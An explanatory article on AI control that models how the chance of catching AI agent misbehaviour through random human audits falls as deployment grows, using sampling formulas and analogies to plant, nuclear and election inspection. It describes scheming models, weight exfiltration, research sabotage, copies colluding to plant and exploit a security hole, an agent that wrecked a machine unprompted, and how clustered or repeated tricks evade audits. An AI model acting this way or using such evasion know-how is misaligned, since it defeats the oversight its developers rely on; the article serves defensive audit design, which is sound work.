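# How the chance of catching AI misbehaviour changes when deployment grows and human review does not

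## What is being audited, by whom, and what a catch achieves

AI control is the part of AI safety research that tries to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is working against its overseers. Redwood Research's *AI Control*, a short summary by the nonprofit that introduced the approach, counts an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is "egregiously misaligned", meaning its goals are badly at odds with what its developers intended. Alignment tries to ensure that the system has no such goals. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* treats alignment and control as two lines of defence. Control is meant to prevent damage when alignment has failed and nobody has noticed.

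Human audits are one of the tools of control. A reviewer closely reads the record of something an AI did and decides whether it was misbehaviour. But companies now run tens of thousands of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision), and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of internal agent activity that people review at less than 0.01%. If the number of actions grows a thousandfold and review hours stay the same, the share of actions audited falls a thousandfold. The chance of catching misbehaviour falls by the same factor if it depends on that share, but not if it depends on the number of audits. Anyone who sets a review budget needs to know which of the two it depends on.

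### How an action reaches a reviewer

An agent that fixes a bug in a company's code opens files, runs commands, edits the code and submits the change. The software that runs the agent records these steps in a transcript. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how frontier AI companies review these transcripts. A separate AI model, the monitor, flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond. This process is called "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted. A team can also audit randomly chosen actions, whether or not the monitor flagged them.

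Requiring a person to approve each action beforehand can make an agent useless. In *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, Shlegeris (2025), who runs Redwood Research, describes a small agent he wrote to run commands on a computer. The first version waited for the user to press Enter before each command. The later version has no such step, because having to approve an innocuous command every five seconds made the agent worthless to a user who wanted to do something else and come back ten minutes later.

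Logging and monitoring grow with computing power. Twice as many agents produce twice as many transcripts, and a company that can pay for the extra agents can usually pay to store and monitor the extra transcripts. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched old transcripts for signs that its AI systems had reached the internet during tests and training. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for traces such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. A human team that audits 480 transcripts a day, working every day, would need more than fifty years to review those 9.2 million.

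Review hours cannot be increased this way. A reviewer needs training, permission to read sensitive material and time to work out what happened, and the second reviewer costs as much as the first. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* explains the difficulty in terms of computer security. Companies guard against their own engineers with measures that depend on human labour, such as having a colleague review each code change, which is practical because there are few engineers. They rely on automatic restrictions to guard against outside users, because there are many of them. AI agents need the broad access of an engineer, but they outnumber the people watching them, as users do.

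### The quantities

Each quantity below refers to some fixed period, such as a day or a quarter.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment volume | N | the number of actions that the AI takes |
| Review capacity | n | the number of audits that the available human hours allow |
| Audited fraction | n/N | the share of all actions that a human reviews |
| Misbehaviour count | k | the number of bad actions |
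| Misbehaviour rate | r = k/N | the share of all actions that are bad |
| Hit rate | d | the chance that an audit of a bad action recognises it as bad |
| Catch probability | P(catch) | the chance that reviewers audit and recognise at least one bad action |

An action is one unit of AI behaviour that a person could review, such as a code change, a command or a whole working session. The choice of unit has to stay the same throughout, because a session with 300 commands can count as one action or as 300, which changes N. Smaller units are quicker to audit, but they make it easier to miss harm that shows up only across several of them. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* gives an example with three copies of a model. One writes code with a subtle security hole. Another reviews the code and leaves out the test that would expose the hole, an omission that looks minor on its own. The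 third uses the hole to try to take full control of a computer in the data centre.

A bad action is one that a competent reviewer with enough time would judge to be misbehaviour. The definition specifies enough time because the reviewer who gets the case may be tired and have only fifteen minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar standard for testing human overseers on past cases, which is to establish the truth about each case with sufficient time and resources, then compare it with what overseers catch under their normal load. This comparison gives the hit rate d. If careful re-examination finds 10 bad actions among those audited, and reviewers had recognised 7 of them, d is about 0.7.

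A company can count N and n, but it has to estimate d, and it is trying to find out k and r. When volume grows, k and r can't both stay the same. If 5 of 100,000 actions are bad, k is 5 and r is 0.005%. If volume then rises to 1 million and the agents behave as before, r stays at 0.005% and k rises to 50. If k instead stays at 5, r falls to 0.0005%. Any claim about how growth changes the catch probability therefore assumes something about k or r, and people often leave that assumption unstated.

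### What one catch is worth

Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares catching a spy among a company's employees with catching a "schemer", an AI that conceals its misalignment while working against its overseers. Catching a scheming model just once might help enormously, whereas a company that exposes one spy learns little about the rest of its staff, and other spies might still escape notice.

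Ten thousand agents working on ten thousand tasks can all be copies of one model. Copies share the same weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model behaves. If one copy deliberately plants a security hole, whatever in the weights produced the act is present in every other copy too. The act is therefore evidence about all of them, in a way that one employee's misconduct is not evidence about other employees.

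A reader's comment under *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* imagines a firm with 100 human developers, one of whom keeps pushing insecure code. The firm can dismiss that person and lose 1% of its developers. If the firm instead had 100 agents running on one model, any fix would have to apply to all 100.

The simplest response to a proven case of misbehaviour is to stop using the model. Redwood Research also lists options for a company that keeps using it: rerun the incident with small changes to find other situations that set off the same behaviour, check which safeguards worked, train better monitors on the example, and run those monitors over old transcripts to look for earlier attempts. In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at something disastrous, and overseers have a 99% chance of catching each one. Any attempt they miss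 succeeds. If nobody learns anything from the catches, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If each catch halves the chance that the next attempt gets through, the total is about 2% (1% plus 0.5% plus 0.25% and so on). The difference comes mostly from what people do after a catch. The halving is a guess made for the illustration, and a real company might learn much less from its first catch.

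### When a catch proves less

All this presumes that the case is proven, and Redwood Research sets a demanding standard of proof. The company must be able to show inputs on which the deployed model itself, not a similar one, takes catastrophic actions far more often than accident would explain. Meeting that standard probably takes a huge investigation, after a series of smaller ones. A fifteen-minute audit is at most the first of the series. The catch probability in the table is only the chance that a reviewer recognises a bad action and so starts the investigation. If the evidence stays ambiguous after that, the company has a worrying transcript and no firm conclusion about the other copies.

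Some bad actions are blunders. Shlegeris once asked an agent to work out how to log in to another machine. The agent succeeded, then went on unprompted to start reinstalling the operating system, and left the computer unable to start. A reviewer would be right to mark that as bad. Other copies may well be just as careless, since they share the same weights, but the incident is poor evidence of hidden aims. It is a reason to tighten permissions more than to shut the model down.

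thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's report of August 2026, relays a set of definitions that help here. Anthropic leaves honest mistakes out of misalignment altogether. It also separates pervasive misalignment, which occurs over a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which needs conditions narrow enough that testing could plausibly miss it. thezvi doubts that the context-dependent kind is much less dangerous, since the narrow condition might simply be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. That seems right as a point about danger. For reading a single catch, though, the distinction is useful, because copies share weights without sharing circumstances. *The Pando Problem* distinguishes the individual conversation, where the context shapes how the AI behaves, from the trained model behind all the conversations. *Different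 senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* adds that some copies draw on a common memory, such as a searchable store of notes, while others do not. If an agent misbehaved because of something in its notes, copies without those notes may be harmless, and investigators have to vary the circumstances before they can tell.

A catch can also come too late. Offline review happens after the act, and a company cannot take back weights already copied to an outside server. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours.

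A catch does not guarantee a response. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* expects that some developers would keep deploying a model after strong evidence that it was scheming, perhaps because they believed they needed it to counter risks from other AIs, or perhaps without good justification. It does not expect companies to meet its bare minimum for a reasonable company, which is to disclose the finding publicly and halt virtually all use of models at least as capable until an independent group with safety expertise judges that redeployment would reduce risk.

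### A few grave actions, or many small ones

Redwood Research points out that a model operating at high volume can hide a handful of catastrophic actions among many others, or spread smaller and subtler failures across many actions. Review teams need to handle the two differently.

Copying a model's weights to an outside server is a serious act, and one success may be enough, so k could be 1 for an entire year. Investigation would clearly show an attempt at something unacceptable, so d may be fairly high once a reviewer opens the right transcript. The difficulty is getting that transcript to a reviewer.

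Research sabotage is the standard example of harm that builds up. *Low-stakes Control* (Hebbar, 2025) describes AI systems that withhold good ideas or use subtle bugs to make promising safety techniques look unpromising. In this case k is large and reviewers constantly see bad actions, but each one looks like an ordinary mistake, so d may be close to zero. Redwood Research calls these failures "chronic", as opposed to the "acute" failure of a single attack, and notes that the whole pattern of a chronic failure can be overwhelming evidence even though no single action is.

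Small samples are less of a handicap against chronic failures. Redwood Research argues that a developer could in principle deal with these failures by rating a small fraction of the AI's actions after the fact and training it on the ratings, provided the ratings are good enough. The approach depends mostly on the quality of the ratings, because reviewers who cannot tell sabotage from sloppiness will not detect sabotage even in a thousand audits.

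The probability of a catch is most useful as a measure for grave actions, because recognising even one changes what the company knows. In slow sabotage, a single recognised bug is weak evidence, so reviewers would learn more from how often flaws occur and whether they all favour the same outcome.

### The example team

Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who each spend 6 hours a day on audits and complete 4 an hour. The team's daily capacity is then n = 20 × 6 × 4 = 480 audits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises companies to treat review capacity as a budget, with a maximum load that each reviewer can sustain. The 480 audits are such a budget, since the team cannot exceed that number for long by trying harder.

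The company's agents take 10,000 actions a day at first, and this number grows in tenfold steps to 10 million. The company hires no more reviewers, and each audit still takes 15 minutes.

| Actions a day (N) | Audited fraction (n/N) | Audits | Reviewers needed to audit everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 1 action in 21 | 417 |
| 100,000 | 0.48% | 1 action in 208 | 4,167 |
| 1 million | 0.048% | 1 action in 2,083 | 41,667 |
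| 10 million | 0.0048% | 1 action in 20,833 | 416,667 |

Even at the lowest volume, full coverage would take about twenty times the staff, and at the highest it would take as many workers as a large city has.

Real companies already operate at the volumes in the table. SecurityBrief, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, or roughly 70,000 to 650,000 a day. Pistillo and colleagues infer from figures Anthropic has published that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. That is 7 to 14 million a day, the scale of the table's bottom row.

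## Does the audited fraction or the number of audits decide the catch probability?

As deployment grows, the audited fraction n/N decides the catch probability if the number of bad actions k stays the same, and the number of audits n decides it if the misbehaviour rate r stays the same. Both results come from one formula, which applies when a team randomly picks which actions to audit.

### The chance of missing everything

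Suppose the agents take N actions, k of them bad, and the team audits n different actions chosen at random, with every set of n equally likely. Assume for now that reviewers recognise every bad action they audit (d = 1). The catch probability is then 1 minus the chance that the team misses every bad action.

Mathematicians write C(N, n) for the number of different sets of n things that one can pick from N. A set with no bad actions in it must come entirely from the N − k harmless ones, so there are C(N − k, n) such sets. The chance of missing everything is therefore

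P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

This is the zero case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes how many bad items turn up in a sample drawn without repeats. If a team audits 2 of 10 actions and 3 of the 10 are bad, there are 45 possible pairs to audit, and 21 of them contain no bad actions. The team therefore misses all 3 bad actions with probability 21/45, or 46.7%.

Two approximations make the formula easier to use. One follows the audits. The first audit lands on a harmless action with probability 1 − k/N, which is 7/10 in the example. After that, one harmless action has left the pool, so the second audit misses with probability 6/9, which is slightly lower. Ignoring this small change gives

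P(miss) ≈ (1 − k/N)ⁿ

The other approximation follows the bad actions. Imagine that the team has already chosen what to audit, and scatter the k bad actions over the N places. Each lands outside the audited set with probability 1 − n/N, and ignoring the same kind of small change gives

P(miss) ≈ (1 − n/N)ᵏ

In *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest derive both versions for officials who check electronic election results against paper ballots. They note that the exact formula gives the same answer if the number of bad objects and the number of audits are swapped. In the tiny example, C(8, 3) / C(10, 3) is 56/120, again 46.7%. They also prove that neither approximation ever understates the chance of missing. In this example, the approximations give 49% and 51.2%.

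For small x, 1 − x is close to exp(−x), where exp is the exponential function. Applying this to either approximation leads to the same place:

P(catch) ≈ 1 − exp(−nk/N)

A random sample contains nk/N bad actions on average. If 100 of 10,000 actions are bad and the example team audits 480, the sample contains 4.8 bad actions on average. The exact chance that it contains none is 0.71%. The approximations give 0.73% for (1 − n/N)ᵏ, 0.80% for (1 − k/N)ⁿ and 0.82% for exp(−nk/N).

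The quantity nk/N equals both the audited fraction times the count, (n/N) × k, and the number of audits times the rate, n × r. It depends only on the audited fraction if k is fixed, and only on the number of audits if r is fixed.

The approximations fail when the team audits a large share of the actions. If the team audits all N actions and one is bad, it is certain to catch the bad one, but 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ gives a chance of only about 63%, because the formula allows the same action to be drawn more than once. EPPO's *Sampling of consignments for visual phytosanitary inspection* (2006), a European standard for inspecting imported plants, switches to the exact formula when inspectors look at more than 5% of a consignment. The example team stays below that threshold, auditing 4.8% of actions at its lowest volume and far less at higher volumes.

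### What the example team catches

The team makes 480 audits a day at every volume. With perfect audits, its chance of catching at least one bad action on a given day is as follows.

| Actions a day (N) | 1 bad action | 100 bad actions | 1% of actions bad | 0.01% of actions bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.48% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 4.7% |
| 1 million | 0.048% | 4.7% | 99.2% | 4.7% |
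| 10 million | 0.0048% | 0.48% | 99.2% | 4.7% |

With one bad action, the catch probability is simply the audited fraction, and it falls tenfold at every step.

With 100 bad actions a day, the first tenfold rise in volume cuts the catch probability from 99.3% to 38.2%, and each later one divides it by roughly eight to ten. The first drop is smaller because at 10,000 actions the sample contains nearly five bad actions on average, and the team needs to catch only one. Once the average is well below one, the catch probability falls almost in proportion to the audited fraction. A company could grow for some time without noticing any weakness in its audits, then lose most of its chance of a catch in the next tenfold expansion. With 1,000 bad actions a day instead of 100, the steep part would start one row later.

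When 1% of actions are bad, the team is just as likely to catch one at 10 million actions as at 10,000, although the share it audits is a thousand times smaller. But if only one action in 10,000 is bad, the team has less than a 5% chance of a catch on any day, at any volume.

Now suppose that the company hires enough reviewers to keep auditing 4.8% of actions.

| Actions a day (N) | Audits a day | Reviewers | 1 bad action | 100 bad actions | 0.01% of actions bad |
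|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 480 | 20 | 4.8% | 99.3% | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 4,800 | 200 | 4.8% | 99.3% | 38.9% |
| 1 million | 48,000 | 2,000 | 4.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 million | 480,000 | 20,000 | 4.8% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

When the number of reviewers grows with volume, the pattern reverses. The chance of a catch stays level in the columns with a fixed number of bad actions and rises in the column with a fixed rate. At the highest volume, 20,000 reviewers have the same 4.8% chance of finding a single bad action that 20 reviewers had at the start. If 1% of actions were bad, most of those reviewers would be unnecessary, because 20 already had a 99.2% chance of finding at least one.

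### The 2% rule in plant inspection

Border inspectors who check imported plants for pests face the same choice between a fixed percentage and a fixed number. Many of them examine 2% of the units in each consignment. *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), compares this rule with hypergeometric sampling, in which inspectors use the exact formula to choose a sample size that gives a 95% chance of finding an infestation. The comparison assumes that 0.5% of the units are infested.

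| Units in the consignment | Size of a 2% sample | Chance that the 2% sample finds an infested unit | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 9.5% | 450 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 63.3% | 581 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 100.0% | 596 |
| 200,000 | 4,000 | 100.0% | 597 |

The third column follows from the average number of infested units in the 2% sample, which is 0.1 for the consignment of 1,000, 1 for 10,000 and 10 for 100,000. The last column barely changes above 10,000 units, so an inspector who examined about 600 units every time would have a good chance of finding an infestation in any large consignment. EPPO makes a similar comparison for trucks on which 10% of the boxes are infested. On a 50-box truck, a 2% sample is one box, which gives a 10% chance of finding the infestation. On a 3,000-box truck, it is 60 boxes, about twice as many as are needed for a 95% chance.

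These figures show that the 2% rule is wrong for a target expressed as a percentage. But NAPPO adds that if inspectors want to detect an absolute number of infested units, a fixed-percentage sample is equally reliable for consignments of any size. The level columns in the example team's second table show the same thing.

NAPPO also estimates how many infested units get through, by multiplying the chance that a consignment passes inspection by the number of infested units left in it. The 95% samples let through an average of 2.4 infested units with a consignment of 10,000, and about 50 with a consignment of 200,000. The 2% rule lets through about 18 at the smaller size and practically none at the larger. The two methods are equally good at about 30,000 units, where 2% comes to 600. NAPPO suggests using the calculated sample below that size, and a fixed percentage or a stricter target above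 it. The international standard, IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), similarly notes that a country that wants to limit the number of infested units in each consignment has to aim to detect a lower percentage of infested units in bigger consignments, since 1% of 1,000 units is 10 and 1% of 10,000 is 100.

The comparison with AI audits is imperfect because catching one case achieves less in an AI audit. An inspector who finds one pest can turn back the whole consignment, but by the time a team reviews AI actions offline, the other bad actions have already happened. The 99.2% is therefore only the chance that the company learns it has a problem. At 10 million actions a day and a 1% rate of bad actions, the team sees about five of the 100,000 bad actions each day.

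### Why intuition goes wrong in both directions

Many people expect a sample to be unreliable unless it covers a large share of the population. Smith (2004), in *A Sample/Population Size Activity*, asked 30 students at the start of an introductory statistics course whether a reliable sample has to include at least 10% of the population. Sixteen said this seemed right. Twenty doubted or rejected the statement that, for large populations, only the absolute size of the sample matters. The students then drew samples of different sizes from populations of 400, 1,000 and 10,000 and compared their results. Afterwards, 26 of the 30 strongly believed the statement.

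The statement is correct for the kind of question that opinion polls answer. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Sampling from large populations* explains that population size has essentially no effect on how much a random sample's results vary, if the population is at least 20 times as large as the sample. Aslam and colleagues illustrate this with sand. If a fixed share of the grains are black, a handful will almost certainly include a black one, whether it comes from a cup or a beach.

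Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle at volumes like the example team's. Los Alamos National Laboratory has to verify its stock of nuclear material by measuring a random sample of items. In *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, Wendelberger calculates that 99 items are enough for a 95% chance of finding a defect if 3% of items are defective, and 29 are enough if 10% are defective. Both numbers hold whether the stock has 15,000 items or 10 million. Some AI audits also fit this pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff still understand the research that AI does for them. It finds that 17 audits a quarter give a 99% chance of exposing a failure if 25% of audits would fail.

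So a manager who dismisses the team's audits because they cover only 0.0048% of actions may be making the students' mistake. But someone who knows how polls work can make the opposite mistake and ignore the total number of actions. Macmillan's example is a survey of 1,015 people, which might be one in 254,200 of the population. That is enough to estimate the share of people who hold some opinion. But the chance of the survey reaching one particular person would be 1 in 254,200, and it would halve if the population doubled. The chance of auditing a single bad action likewise halves if the number of actions doubles and the number of audits stays the same.

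Research on data storage shows how both situations can arise in one system. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues describe how a customer can check that a storage company still holds a file by asking for proof about randomly chosen blocks. If the company has corrupted 1% of a 10,000-block file, checking 460 blocks has a more than 99% chance of revealing it. Those are nearly the example team's numbers, and a larger file with 1% corrupted would need no more checks. But the same spot checks cannot reliably detect the corruption of a single byte, and changing one bit may be enough to destroy an encrypted file.

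In *Robust Remote Data Checking*, Curtmola, Khan and Burns (2008) solve this by having the customer add redundant data to the file before storing it, so that any small part that goes missing can be rebuilt. An attacker who wants to do real damage then has to delete a large share of the file, which random checks detect easily. In effect, k is a sizeable fraction of N whenever the damage matters. An AI company could hope for something similar where serious harm takes many separate bad actions, but this seems much harder to arrange for a single grave act such as stealing a model's weights.

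Election audits go wrong in both ways too. McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues (2007), in *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing*, criticise laws that require officials to recount a fixed percentage of precincts by hand. If 8% of precincts have miscounts, recounting 60 precincts gives at least a 99% chance of finding one, however many precincts there are. Recounting 10% gives a chance below 60% when there are 100 precincts. But they do not recommend 60 for every election, because when the margin is very thin, a few miscounts could change the winner, and finding them may take a complete recount.

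Careless mistakes probably increase in proportion to an AI company's volume of work, at least while the work stays similar, because agents that do ten times as much of it have ten times as many chances to blunder. Bad actions caused by flaws that training has given to every copy of a model may increase the same way. Rare deliberate acts have no such reason to become more numerous as volume grows, and an adversary may be able to choose k. Bad actions can also increase more slowly than volume. If volume grows a hundredfold and bad actions only tenfold, the average number of bad actions in the sample falls to a tenth.

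A company that reports only that it audits 1% of its agents' actions, or only that it audits 480 actions a day, leaves out half of what an outsider needs to work out the catch probability. With the 1% figure, the outsider has to assume the number of bad actions. Aslam and colleagues note that a 1% sample is adequate, by a 95% standard, only if there are about 300 or more bad objects to find. With the 480 figure, the outsider has to assume the fraction of actions that are bad.

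All these results also require random selection, which is easy to get wrong. In a poll, people can refuse to answer, and Scientific American's *The Secret Sauce in Opinion Polling Can Also Be a Source of Spoilage* warns that larger samples do not cancel the resulting bias and that larger populations magnify it. Reviewers might also bias their sample by drawing only from short or complete transcripts, in which case they would miss every bad action in the other transcripts, whatever n is.

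### When reviewers miss what they audit

When the hit rate d is below 1, the team catches any particular bad action with probability (n/N) × d, since someone has to audit it and then recognise it. When the audited fraction and the misbehaviour rate are both small, this has almost the same effect as replacing n with nd:

P(catch) ≈ 1 − exp(−ndk/N)

Imperfect audits lower the catch probability but don't change whether it depends on the audited fraction or the number of audits. With a hit rate of 0.5, the team's 480 audits are equivalent to 240 perfect ones. If there are 100 bad actions at every volume, the team's chance of catching at least one is 91.2% at 10,000 actions a day, 21.4% at 100,000, 2.4% at 1 million and 0.24% at 10 million. If 1% of actions are bad, the chance is about 91% at every volume.

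IPPC makes the same correction by multiplying the infestation rate by the efficacy of inspection. In its tables for large consignments, halving the efficacy doubles the sample needed for a 95% chance of detecting a 1% infestation, from 299 to 598.

The exponential shortcut becomes inaccurate when the team audits a large share of the actions. Suppose the team audits every action once, only one is bad, and reviewers have a 50% chance of recognising it (d = 0.5). The true catch probability is 50%, but the formula gives 39%. The team cannot do better than 50% if it audits each action only once.

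A more serious problem is that the formula assumes reviewers have an independent chance of recognising each bad action they audit. Copies of one model may repeat the same trick, and reviewers who fail to understand it once may fail every time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are bad, all of the same kind, and there is a 50% chance that reviewers always recognise that kind and a 50% chance that they never do. The average hit rate is still 0.5, but the catch probability is about 50% instead of 91%. Extra audits would add almost nothing, because the team is already nearly certain to audit at least one bad action.

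### When bad actions come in clusters

Pests tend to cluster in a few boxes, and an agent's bad actions may cluster in a few sessions, for instance if it acts on a corrupted instruction all afternoon. IPPC and EPPO both say that clustering always lowers the chance of finding an infestation. NAPPO disagrees about simple random samples of individual units, which it says work as intended whether or not the pests are clustered. The exact formula supports NAPPO, since it depends on how many items are bad but not on where they are. Clustering does lower the chance of detection when inspectors pick a box at random and examine everything in it.

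Reading whole sessions helps reviewers, because a command often makes sense only alongside the commands before it. Suppose 100,000 commands are split into 1,000 sessions of 100, and all 100 bad commands are in one session. If the team audits 480 commands picked at random from the whole pool, it has a 38.2% chance of finding at least one bad command, as in the table. If it spends the same effort reading whole sessions picked at random, it reads an average of 4.8 sessions a day, and its chance of opening the bad one is 4.8 in 1,000, or 0.48%. Auditing 480 random commands would give the same chance if the pool held only one bad command, because reading whole sessions puts the 100 bad commands either all in the sample or all out of it.

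Reading whole sessions doesn't lower the catch probability if the bad commands are spread out. If 100 of 1,000 sessions contain one bad command each, reading 4.8 sessions gives a catch probability of about 40%.

Most real cases would lie between these extremes. For partial clustering the plant-health standards use the beta-binomial distribution, which adds a number θ for how strongly the bad items bunch together. If a team reads m sessions of s actions each, and a share r of all actions is bad, then

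P(miss) ≈ (1 + sθ)^(−mr/θ)

As θ approaches zero, this becomes exp(−msr), the earlier formula with n = ms. Suppose the team reads 24 sessions of 20 actions, which again makes 480, and 1% of actions are bad. The catch probability is 99.2% without clustering and about 93% with θ at 0.1. NAPPO quotes values of θ between 0.0056 and 0.123 for a virus in tobacco plants, so 0.1 is fairly strong clustering by that standard. Bad actions could be far more clustered than that when agents share a faulty instruction.

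A company would have to estimate θ from its own past cases, which takes a lot of data. When NAPPO simulated this estimation with 600 samples from each consignment, one consignment provided far too little data, and the estimates became usable only with more than 30 or 40 consignments.

A team that does not know θ can protect itself by spreading its audits over many sessions. If it reads one command from each of 480 sessions in the extreme case above, it has a 48% chance of sampling the bad session, where every command is bad. However, a reviewer who sees a command without its context may well fail to recognise that it is bad, which lowers d. Even if d dropped to 0.1, the catch probability would be 4.8%, ten times what the team gets from reading 4.8 sessions in full with perfect detection.

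## Choosing how many actions to audit, and reading a clean result

To set a review budget, a company first decides what its audits must catch and what chance of missing it is acceptable, then calculates how many audits that requires. Let b be the acceptable probability of a miss, so b = 0.05 means a 95% chance of a catch. The target can be a rate, such as 1% of actions being bad, or a fixed amount of harm, such as the hundred bad actions it might take to ruin a research project. The two targets may require similar numbers of audits at low volume, but those numbers diverge as volume grows.

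### Sample size for a target rate

If a share r of all actions is bad, n random audits miss every bad action with probability of about (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives

n = ln(b) / ln(1 − r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result has to be rounded up to a whole number. N does not appear in the formula, so the answer is the same for 10,000 actions and for 10 million.

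*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* contains a good check, a table of how many audits are needed for a chosen chance of seeing at least one failure. A team fails an audit if none of its members can explain an important part of the research that AI did for them.

| Share of audits that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
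| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula reproduces every entry. For the 17 in the corner, it gives 16.008, which must be rounded up because 16 audits would leave a miss probability of 1.002%, above the permitted 1%.

The table assumes that auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. Independence matters less than it may seem, because a random draw from a complete list of projects works equally well when failures cluster in one department, just as it does when pests cluster.

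Fewer audits are needed when the list is short. In a unit with 40 projects a quarter, 10 of which would fail, 13 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because each sound project audited noticeably raises the chance that the next one fails. However, Darby, in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, found that one technique from Sandia National Laboratories for testing nuclear weapons called for too few tests. The error was unimportant for a large stockpile but not for a small one.

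Misbehaviour by AI agents is probably much rarer than 5%. The same formula gives these sample sizes for lower rates, with the example team's 480 audits a day in the last column.

| Misbehaviour rate | 90% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance | Team's time for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 1 day |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10 days |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 96 days |

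Each tenfold drop in the rate of bad actions multiplies the number of audits needed by ten. The 96 days are the same at every volume, but the harm done in that time grows with volume. At a rate of 0.01%, agents that take 10,000 actions a day take 96 bad ones in 96 days, and agents that take 10 million a day take 96,000. Even a manager who is satisfied with the sample size should ask how much damage the company can tolerate before the audits are likely to reveal it.

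If the hit rate is d, the formula uses rd in place of r, so a hit rate of 0.5 roughly doubles every number in the second table.

When failures are rare, *Comprehension Audits* recommends relying on signs of risk to choose what to audit, while still selecting some projects at random so that auditors can follow trends. It lets auditors skip a full audit if the evidence on a project convinces them it is unnecessary, but not if the project was selected at random. Otherwise, auditors could drop the tedious or awkward cases, and the sample would no longer be random.

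### Sample size for a fixed amount of harm

Nuclear inspectors have long had to plan inspections around a fixed amount of harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear facilities to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The operator declares what each container holds, and inspectors measure a random sample of containers to check the declarations. They need to know whether enough material for a bomb is missing, whatever share of the stock that is.

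The agency defines "enough" as a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses in processing. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists this as 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment.

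Suppose that every container in a store holds 2 kg of plutonium. A thief who replaces the contents with dummy material must empty 4 containers to get 8 kg. In general, the thief must empty m containers, where m is the significant quantity divided by the amount in each container, rounded up. As with bad actions, all m escape a random sample of n with probability of about (1 − n/N)^m. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the agency's formula:

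n = N(1 − b^(1/m))

If the thief needs 4 containers (m = 4) and inspectors want a 90% chance of detection (b = 0.1), then 0.1^(1/4) is about 0.562, so they have to measure 43.8% of the containers. That is 438 of 1,000 or 4,377 of 10,000. The sample grows in proportion to N because the thief needs only 4 containers, however many there are.

The share that must be checked falls quickly as m rises. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, where inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. A thief would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, so inspectors need to measure only 470 of the 12,000, or 3.9%. When m is large, n is about 2.3N/m for a 90% chance of detection, 3N/m for 95% and 4.6N/m for 99%.

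For an AI company, m is the number of bad actions needed to do the harm in question. The next table shows how many actions a company would need to audit each day for a 90% chance of catching at least one of m bad actions, assuming that reviewers recognise every bad action they audit.

| Actions a day (N) | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,377 | 228 | 23 |
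| 100,000 | 90,000 | 43,766 | 2,277 | 230 |
| 1 million | 900,000 | 437,659 | 22,763 | 2,300 |
| 10 million | 9 million | 4,376,587 | 227,628 | 23,000 |

With its 480 audits, the example team meets the target for harm that takes 100 bad actions until volume reaches about 21,000 actions a day. For harm that takes 1,000 bad actions, it meets the target until volume reaches about 209,000 a day. If one action is enough, as it may be when an agent copies a model's weights to an outside server, the team would have to audit 90% of all actions, which it can't do at any volume in the table.

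AI has no neat equivalent of the 8 kg. Physics sets a rough lower limit on the material needed for a bomb, but a company has to use its judgment to estimate how many subtle bugs would spoil a safety experiment, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The audit budget would then be wrong by about the same factor. Even so, a company that writes down its estimate of m gives outsiders a figure to dispute, which they don't get from "we audit 1% of actions".

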